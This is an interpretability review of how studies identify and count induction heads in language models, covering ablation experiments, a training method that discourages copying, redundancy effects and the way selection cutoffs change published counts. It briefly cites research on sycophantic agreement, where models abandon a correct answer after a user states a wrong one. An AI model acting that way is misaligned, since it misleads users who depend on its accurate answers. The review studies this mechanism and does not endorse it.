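Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the exclusion test on three models of similar design. The first was an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with 36 layers. The second started training with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating a block of four, with the copies then training independently. The third used one eight-layer block twice, so it applied 36 layers with only 28 sets of weights. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

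Kapl and colleagues removed between 1% and 20% of the heads by mean ablation, counting each use of a looped head separately. In all three models, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot answers and induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But when the researchers removed larger shares of the heads, losing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary model on both measures.

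They also tracked the damage by position in texts of 4,096 tokens, after removing 9% of the heads. The effect of removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the effect of removing induction heads kept growing through the text. Induction heads eventually became more important in the grown and looped models, but function-vector heads remained more important throughout in the ordinary model. Which kind of head matters more therefore depends on the task, how the model was built, and the position in the text.

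Kapl and colleagues interpret the grown model's larger drops as a sign that it relies more on induction heads. But its top heads had higher prefix-matching scores than the ordinary model's, so removing the same percentage of heads probably removed more induction from the grown model.

### Training a model not to copy

Ablation tests whether a trained model uses its induction heads. It doesn't show whether the model needed them to learn its other abilities, since it could have used induction early in training and later stopped using it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Without Copying* by discouraging induction from the start of training.

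They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 40 billion tokens. For one of them, which they call HAPAX, they left out of the training loss every token that induction could have predicted correctly. If $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, the omitted positions are

$$\{\,j : (x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\ \text{for some}\ i<j\,\}$$

In a text with "Mr Dursley" twice, the second "Dursley" didn't count towards the loss, although it stayed in the model's input. This rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. Positions where copying would give the wrong answer, such as a "Potter" after the second "Mr", still counted, so training penalised literal copying.

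HAPAX's accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. It also did worse on 23 of the 24 tasks with a significant difference in which the answer appears in the question, such as picking the first word from a list. On tasks that call for a new answer, 21 showed a significant difference, and HAPAX did better on 13 of them. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, with five examples per prompt:

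| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of three words | 94.9 | 19.1 |
| Name a country's capital | 29.6 | 42.3 |
| Give the plural of a noun | 62.0 | 77.1 |
| Judge sentiment | 64.1 | 15.8 |
| Judge sentiment, with the correct label absent from the examples | 2.8 | 35.4 |

Şahin and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model sometimes succeeded by copying labels from the examples. When they removed the correct answer from the examples, HAPAX did better than the ordinary model on 24 of 25 tasks. This comparison favours HAPAX on tasks with few labels. If the only choices are positive and negative, all five examples then show the wrong one, and a model that copies labels will nearly always fail. The results for capitals and plurals are more informative, because their answers rarely appear in the examples even when none are removed.

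HAPAX kept many of its few-shot abilities even though its token-loss difference fell below zero. At positions that induction couldn't predict, its predictions improved slightly more over the course of a text than the ordinary model's did. This supports Yin and Steinhardt's view that the token-loss difference mostly measures copying.

The researchers also trained a stricter version, which omitted tokens when an identical or similar pair had appeared earlier. This excluded 52.5% of the tokens and reduced accuracy on repeated random tokens by 89%. The stricter model did worse than the ordinary one on 18 of the 24 new-answer tasks with a significant difference, but better on most translation tasks. The similarity rule excluded many words of the same language but kept most translations, so the amount and kind of remaining training text may explain this pattern better than the loss of copying.

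HAPAX shows that a model can learn many few-shot tasks with much less induction than usual. An ordinary model has the opportunity to learn induction, so it may still use induction for those tasks. HAPAX also kept some prefix matching. Its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores averaged 0.40, compared with 0.61 in the ordinary model, and one scored close to 1.

Şahin and colleagues then ablated HAPAX's heads one at a time on repeated random tokens. For six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, removing the head raised the probability of the correct token. These six attended to the right token but tended to raise the probability of other tokens. Labelling all ten as induction heads by prefix matching alone would therefore be wrong for most of them. HAPAX is unusual because its training discouraged copying, and the ordinary model's top ten heads didn't show the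 same pattern.

### Why a small effect doesn't disprove the label

A model can have several heads that do the same job, so that losing one makes little difference. Suppose two induction heads each add 15 to the logit of the correct token, and the other 49,999 tokens in the vocabulary have logits of 0. The correct token's probability is then:

| Heads left | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|
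| Both | Almost 100% |
| Either one | 98.5% |
| Neither | 0.002% |

Removing either head alone lowers performance by 1.5 percentage points, so adding the separate effects suggests that removing both would lower it by about 3 points. Removing both actually lowers it by almost 100. Either head has nearly enough effect on the logit by itself, so performance barely drops when one is removed, even though the other behaves as before.

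The rescaling in layer normalisation can hide a head's effect in a similar way. In an extreme case, two heads write the same vector and the stream contains nothing else. Removing one head halves the vector, and normalisation restores it to its original length, so the prediction doesn't change. Olsson and colleagues warn that this could mask the importance of heads that do similar things. They also describe an MLP mechanism that normally uses two heads but works reasonably well with one.

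Other heads can also change their behavior to compensate for a removed head, as the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small do. The ablated model then relies partly on a different mechanism from the intact one, so the drop in performance underestimates what the removed head did in the intact model.

Redundancy is likely in the grown model of Kapl and colleagues, because ten of its 12 highest-scoring heads come from duplicating just two heads in the original four-layer model. Removing one of the ten might have little effect if others from the same original head still do similar work, although the copies trained separately after each duplication and may have diverged.

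Removing related heads together reduces this problem. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, groups heads without running the model at all. For a component that writes to the residual stream through matrix $W$ and a later one that reads from it through matrix $R$, the strength of the connection is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ is 0 if the reader ignores everything the writer adds, and can't exceed 1. For randomly oriented matrices, $C^2$ averages $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream. In GPT-2 small, $d$ is 768, so a typical chance value of $C$ is about 0.04.

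Wang used these values to sort heads into communities. One community contained all five of the model's known induction heads and two of its three name movers, and removing the whole community reduced the model's copying from context by 94.7%. This is good evidence that the group matters, but the reduction came from removing all of its members together, including those that aren't induction heads.

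### Why a large effect doesn't prove the label

Removing a previous-token head can stop a model from repeating random tokens, so anyone relying on ablation alone would mistake it for an induction head. Şahin and colleagues avoided this error by ablating heads only at the last position. This left the previous-token head active at earlier positions, where it helps with the match, so a fall in probability was more likely to come from removing the heads that did the copying.

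The risk of misinterpreting a removal result is greater on few-shot tasks, because a head that scores highly on random tokens may also carry information about the task, and removing the head takes away both functions. The large drops that Crosbie and Shutova measured could therefore come from removing induction heads, function-vector heads or a mixture. Their blocking experiment blocks a head's attention to particular tokens instead of removing its whole output. This narrows the possibilities but doesn't exclude heads that read the labels for another purpose.

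Induction can also be mostly disabled without removing a head. Wang combined the connection strengths of all the heads in a model to find two directions in the residual stream, then removed the stream's components along them. In six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, this eliminated 82% to 96% of their ability to do induction. In GPT-2 small, two directions make up less than 0.3% of the stream's width. Because every head was left in place, the result identifies a channel that induction needs but doesn't show which heads do the matching or the copying.

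## Why studies count different numbers of induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova report that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B have a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more. The model has 1,024 heads, so that is about 31 heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* counts seven induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an updated version of the model with the same number of heads and extra training to follow instructions. Both studies repeated sequences of 50 random tokens. The models and inputs are so similar that most of the gap probably comes from how each study turned its scores into a count.

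### Thirty-one heads or seven

The sycophancy paper studies why models abandon a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. It traces this to a small group of "opinion heads", which carry the user's stated opinion to the end of the prompt. Induction heads could have a similar effect by copying the user's answer, so the researchers checked whether the opinion heads were induction heads. They classified a head as an induction head if its prefix-matching and copying scores were both above the 95th percentile.

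Their copying score is a version of the direct-logit score. At each position in the second copy, they compared the head's contribution to the logit of the correct next token, $c$, with its contributions to 512 random tokens that weren't in the sequence. If those contributions have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the score at that position is

$$z = \frac{c-m}{s}$$

By definition, about 5% of heads score above the 95th percentile on any measure, so about 51 of the 1,024 heads passed the prefix-matching test. Only seven of those also passed the copying test. On prefix matching alone, this study would have counted more induction heads than Crosbie and Shutova did.

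If the two models have similar scores, the 95th percentile is somewhat below 0.3, since 51 heads exceed it and only about 31 reach 0.3. The sycophancy paper has the more lenient prefix-matching cutoff but the lower count, so the cutoff can't explain the gap.

If both tests also rank the heads in roughly the same order, at most seven of Crosbie and Shutova's 31 heads would pass the copying test. The other 24 may still copy, because a percentile is relative and a head that strongly promotes the correct token can fail if 51 other heads have higher scores. Some of those 51 may not be induction heads. The 512 comparison tokens never appear in the sequence, so a head that weakly copies every token in the context can promote the correct token above them without favoring it over the other context tokens. Dividing by $s$ also lets a head with a tiny output score as high as one with a large output.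 An induction head that writes mainly for later layers gets a low score, as with any direct-logit measure.

Studies also run the test differently. Crosbie and Shutova used four copies of the sequence, so their scores depend on how they combined the attention to several correct targets. They can't have taken a plain average over every target, because their highest score was 0.98. Combining the attention differently could have moved heads across the 0.3 cutoff. A percentile cutoff is less sensitive to the test procedure because it moves with the scores. If a new procedure doubled every score, the same 51 heads would still be above the 95th percentile.

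The change of model probably matters less, although the evidence is indirect. Bajaj and colleagues report an average prefix-matching score of 0.34 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.31 for the instruction-tuned version. The sycophancy paper compared the same two versions and found that they shared seven of their ten strongest opinion heads and nine of their ten strongest heads for retrieving the answer. Instruction tuning therefore seems to leave most heads in their existing roles, but neither comparison covers the change from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1.

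Of these differences, only the copying test is known to have an effect large enough to explain the gap. Applying both rules to both models would show how much the other differences contribute and would take very little computing time.

The choice of rule can also change a study's conclusions. The sycophancy paper examined 20 opinion heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and 20 in Gemma-2-9B-it. Five of the Mistral heads and three of the Gemma heads passed the prefix-matching test, when only one in 20 would pass by chance. None passed the copying test, so the paper concluded that opinion heads aren't induction heads. By prefix matching alone, a quarter of Mistral's opinion heads would have counted as induction heads.

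### From a score to a label

Prefix-matching and copying scores form a continuum, and Olsson and colleagues found that the distribution was sharper in their small models than in their full-scale ones. If larger models have more heads with intermediate scores, the number counted as induction heads will depend more on the cutoff.

To see how much the rule can matter, suppose a model has 20 heads with these invented prefix-matching scores:

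0.92, 0.81, 0.64, 0.38, 0.33, 0.27, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.00

| Rule | Cutoff for this list | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of heads | — | 1 |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 0.75 | 2 |
| Everything above the largest gap | Between 0.38 and 0.64 | 3 |
| Fixed cutoff | 0.3 | 5 |
| Three robust standard deviations above the median | 0.15 | 6 |
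| Top ten heads | — | 10 |
| Better than uniform attention on two 50-token copies | 0.014 | 15 |

The counts range from 1 to 15 for the same scores. Each rule has a different weakness:

- **Fixed cutoffs** depend on the scale of the score. If a study averaged over targets in a way that halved every score, a cutoff of 0.3 would select three heads instead of five.
- **Chance levels** are useful for ruling heads out, but they include heads that give the target only 2% of their attention.
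- **The largest gap** can move a long way when a single score changes. If the head at 0.64 scored 0.50 instead, the largest gap would be just above it, and the count would fall from three to two.
- **Outlier rules** depend on how a study measures the normal spread of scores. The few high scores in the list raise both the mean and the standard deviation, so the cutoff rises to 0.75 and excludes a head that scores 0.64.

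The robust rule avoids the last problem by using the median absolute deviation. This is the median distance of the scores from their median, which is 0.025 for this list. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the scores follow a bell curve.

Wang had the same problem when selecting unusually strong connections between heads. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the strong connections inflated the estimated spread by up to five times, and 61% of the connections on the map disappeared, so Wang used the robust version. The same argument applies to induction scores if most heads score near zero and a few score very high.

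### When the rule fixes the number

A rule that selects the top ten heads always selects ten, even in an untrained model. Likewise, selecting the top 3% of 1,024 heads gives about 31, whatever their scores. These rules identify which heads score highest, but can't measure how common induction heads are.

Most of the ablation studies in the previous section use rules of this kind. Crosbie and Shutova, for example, ablated the top 1% and 3% of heads, which is about 23 and 69 of the 2,304 heads in InternLM2-20B. Bajaj and colleagues removed up to 300 heads, which is 29% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 45% of those in Gemma-2-9B.

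Fixing the number of heads makes sense in an ablation, because researchers can then compare removing high-scoring heads with removing the same number of random ones. But it is misleading for a later paper to cite that number as a finding. Crosbie and Shutova use 3% in two ways that are easy to confuse. They found that 3% of Llama-3-8B's heads scored at least 0.3, and they also chose to remove the top 3% of heads.

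The sycophancy paper's rule counts only heads in the top 5% for both scores, so in a model with 1,024 heads, the count can range from 0 to about 51. If 200 heads both matched prefixes and copied well, the rule would miss at least 149 of them.

The rule would also find induction heads where none exist. If the two scores were unrelated, the expected number of heads in the top 5% for both would be

$$1{,}024 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 \approx 2.6$$

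An untrained model might therefore appear to have two or three induction heads. The seven in Llama are about 2.7 times as many, and the 15 that the paper counts in Mistral are about six times as many. These counts measure how closely the tops of the two rankings agree, so they don't show that Mistral has twice as many induction heads as Llama.

This matters less for the paper's own purpose, which was to test whether particular heads were unusually strong at both prefix matching and copying. A relative rule is suitable for that test, but it is a poor way to compare the number of induction heads in different models.

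### Published counts

The next table includes only results in which the number of heads could vary. Percentages are shares of all the model's heads.

| Study | Model | Total heads | Test | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosbie and Shutova | Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | Prefix matching on random tokens | Score of at least 0.3 | About 31 (3%) |
| *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,024 | Prefix matching and direct-logit copying on random tokens | Above the 95th percentile on both | 7 (0.7%) |
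| Same | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1,024 | Same | Same | 15 (1.5%) |
| Same | Gemma-2-9B-it | 672 | Same | Same | 5 (0.7%) |
| *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* | Mistral-7B | 1,024 | Attention after one-token matches in novels | Clear response | 107 (10%) |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 144 | Role in one task, then prefix matching and direct-logit copying | Top 5 for matching and top 20 for copying | 2 (1.4%) |

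All of these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and none is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its MLP weights for each token. The table therefore can't show how common induction heads are in larger models or in mixture-of-experts models.

The count for GPT-2 small may be low because Wang and colleagues weren't trying to find every induction head. They started with heads that affected the model's output on sentences about two people, then confirmed that two of those heads did induction. Their two don't include head 5.1, for instance, which Kissane and colleagues later found does induction when at least two tokens match. The table leaves out Wang's five induction heads for the same model because Wang took the top five in every model.

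The Mistral counts differ by a factor of seven. The study of novels didn't require heads to copy, and it counted heads that responded clearly to a match rather than heads that scored in the top 5%. It also used ordinary text, where a head may attend to the right token for reasons other than the match. The two studies used different versions of Mistral too, but the criteria alone could account for most of the gap.

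Even the same cutoff can give incompatible counts. Bajaj and colleagues' average of 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B is too high to fit Crosbie and Shutova's results for Llama-3-8B. If 3% of heads score between 0.3 and 0.98 and the rest score below 0.3, the average must be less than

$$0.03 \times 0.98 + 0.97 \times 0.3 \approx 0.32$$

Even that would require nearly every head to score just under 0.3. Bajaj and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.05 and similar scores for most heads. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 79% of the heads, or roughly 800 instead of 31, would reach 0.3.

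Taken literally, their average means that a typical head in Llama-3.1-8B puts a third of its attention on the token that induction would pick. This is hard to believe, because many heads should be attending mostly to the start token or nearby words. Their formula is the standard one for two copies of a sequence, so the cause is probably in how they ran the test or averaged the results. A cutoff of 0.3 from one study shouldn't be applied to the other's scores until someone has explained the difference.

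### Counting heads by their effect

Another approach is to remove heads in order of score and see when the behaviour stops changing. Bajaj and colleagues' ablations provide the data for this, although they didn't use them to count heads. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of a word from the middle of the list. They then measured the probability that the model would predict the word that had followed it. The results for the instruction-tuned models, averaged over 5,000 orderings, were:

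| High-scoring heads removed | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42% | 0.35% | 4.3% | 0.065% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 0.26% | 3.6% | 0.065% |
| 30 | 0.01% | 0.12% | 3.2% | 0.065% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 0.09% | 3.3% | 0.065% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 0.16% | 1.4% | 0.060% |
| 300 | 0.03% | 0.11% | 1.5% | 0.059% |

The probability stops falling after about 30 heads are ablated in Qwen and about 100 in Mistral. In Gemma, it reaches its lowest value, 0.07%, after 40. By this standard, the behaviour is spread over more heads in Mistral than in Qwen. The method doesn't work for Llama, which gave the correct word almost no extra probability even before ablation.

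These numbers are rough. The probabilities are small and don't fall smoothly, and removing 100 heads may damage much else in the model. The test also uses only one-token matches, so it would miss a head like 5.1 in GPT-2 small, which needs longer matches. But unlike a cutoff on scores, the method measures how many high-scoring heads contribute to a particular behaviour.

Wang's results show why this number can differ so much between models. Wang removed the five heads with the highest induction scores from each model and measured how this changed the induction gain, which is the drop in average loss from the first copy of a random sequence to the second.

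| Model | Total heads | Share removed | Induction gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 3.5% | 60.8% |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 0.7% | 3.6% |

Five heads account for most of the gain in the smallest model but almost none of it in the larger two. The larger models may have more induction heads, or the remaining heads may compensate better for the loss. In either case, removing the top five heads from each of the three models would remove very different shares of their ability to do induction.

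### Real differences between models

Some differences in counts would remain even if every study used the same method, partly because models vary in depth. First-layer heads in an ordinary transformer can't do induction, which rules out half the heads in a two-layer model but only 2.5% in a 40-layer one. Percentages from very shallow models therefore aren't directly comparable with those from deep ones.

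The position of induction heads also changes with depth:

| Models | Layers | Where most induction heads are |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models | 2 to 6 | Last layer |
| Their small models with MLPs | 5 and 6 | Second-to-last layer |
| Their full-scale models | 24 and 40 | First half |
| GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, in Tom Lieberum's comment | Various | From the middle onwards |

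The table doesn't support a single rule for where induction heads occur. Bajaj and colleagues cite earlier work on OPT-66B that found these heads clustered in the middle and deep layers, which also doesn't fit the pattern in Olsson and colleagues' largest models. These models differ in architecture and training data as well as size, so depth may not explain the difference.

Bajaj and colleagues found induction heads in both the top and bottom halves of the layers in the four models they studied. Ablating heads from either half alone had less effect than ablating the same number from the whole model. If one half had contained all the highest-scoring heads, restricting the ablation to that half would have made no difference.

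Direct-logit scores leave out what a head contributes through later layers, so requiring a high score may undercount induction heads in models where they are in early layers. This could be another reason so few of Llama's prefix-matching heads passed the sycophancy paper's copying test.

When a study counts induction heads matters most early in training. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, only 1% to 2% of the way through training for the large models. A count from before this point could be close to zero, while any later count would include most of the heads that form. The number can still change afterwards, as it did in Pythia, where some heads lost their induction scores while becoming function-vector heads.

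Instruction tuning seems to have a smaller effect, and its direction varies by model. In Bajaj and colleagues' results, the average score fell slightly in Llama and Mistral, rose from 0.45 to 0.48 in Gemma, and stayed at 0.26 in Qwen. Gemma's increase was mainly in its later layers. A small change in the average could still noticeably alter a count if many heads scored near the cutoff.

The total number of heads is a design choice. Gemma-2-9B has 672 heads, while the slightly smaller Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024. Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model has 40 heads per layer, each 128 numbers wide. If its heads were 64 wide, as in their other full-scale models, it would have 80 per layer and 3,200 in total instead of 1,600. If ten heads did induction in both versions, the share of induction heads would fall from 0.6% to 0.3% with no change in how much induction the model did.

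In looped models, such as the one that Kapl and colleagues studied, an induction head in the repeated block could count once or twice, depending on whether a study counts sets of weights or uses of them.

### What a comparable count has to report

To make its count comparable with others, a paper needs to report:

- the exact model version, including whether it is instruction-tuned and, for a partly trained model, how many tokens it has seen;
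- the total number of heads and how many are in each layer;
- the test input, including the length and number of copies, the token pool, the start token and the number of sequences;
- the formula for each score, including how it combines several correct targets;
- the rule for selecting heads, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the scores;
- how many heads pass each test separately, as well as how many pass both.

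The last item would have made the two Llama studies much easier to compare. About 51 heads passed the prefix-matching test in the sycophancy paper, but readers have to work that number out, and the paper's figure of seven can be mistaken for it.

A paper should also report how far the cutoff can move without changing the result. The sycophancy paper did this for the layer after which the model retrieves its answer, but not for its induction-head counts. Any threshold from 0.050 to 0.131 left that layer unchanged in all three models. In the invented list above, any cutoff from 0.13 to 0.27 gives six heads, but raising it to 0.39 leaves only three.

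Running the same rule on an untrained copy of the model would show how many heads pass by chance. With a rule based on two percentiles, two or three heads can pass even when neither score has anything to do with induction.

The most useful thing to publish is every head's score on each test, which is only 2,048 numbers for a model with 1,024 heads and two tests. Other researchers could then apply their own cutoffs and check whether two studies found different scores or only used different cutoffs.
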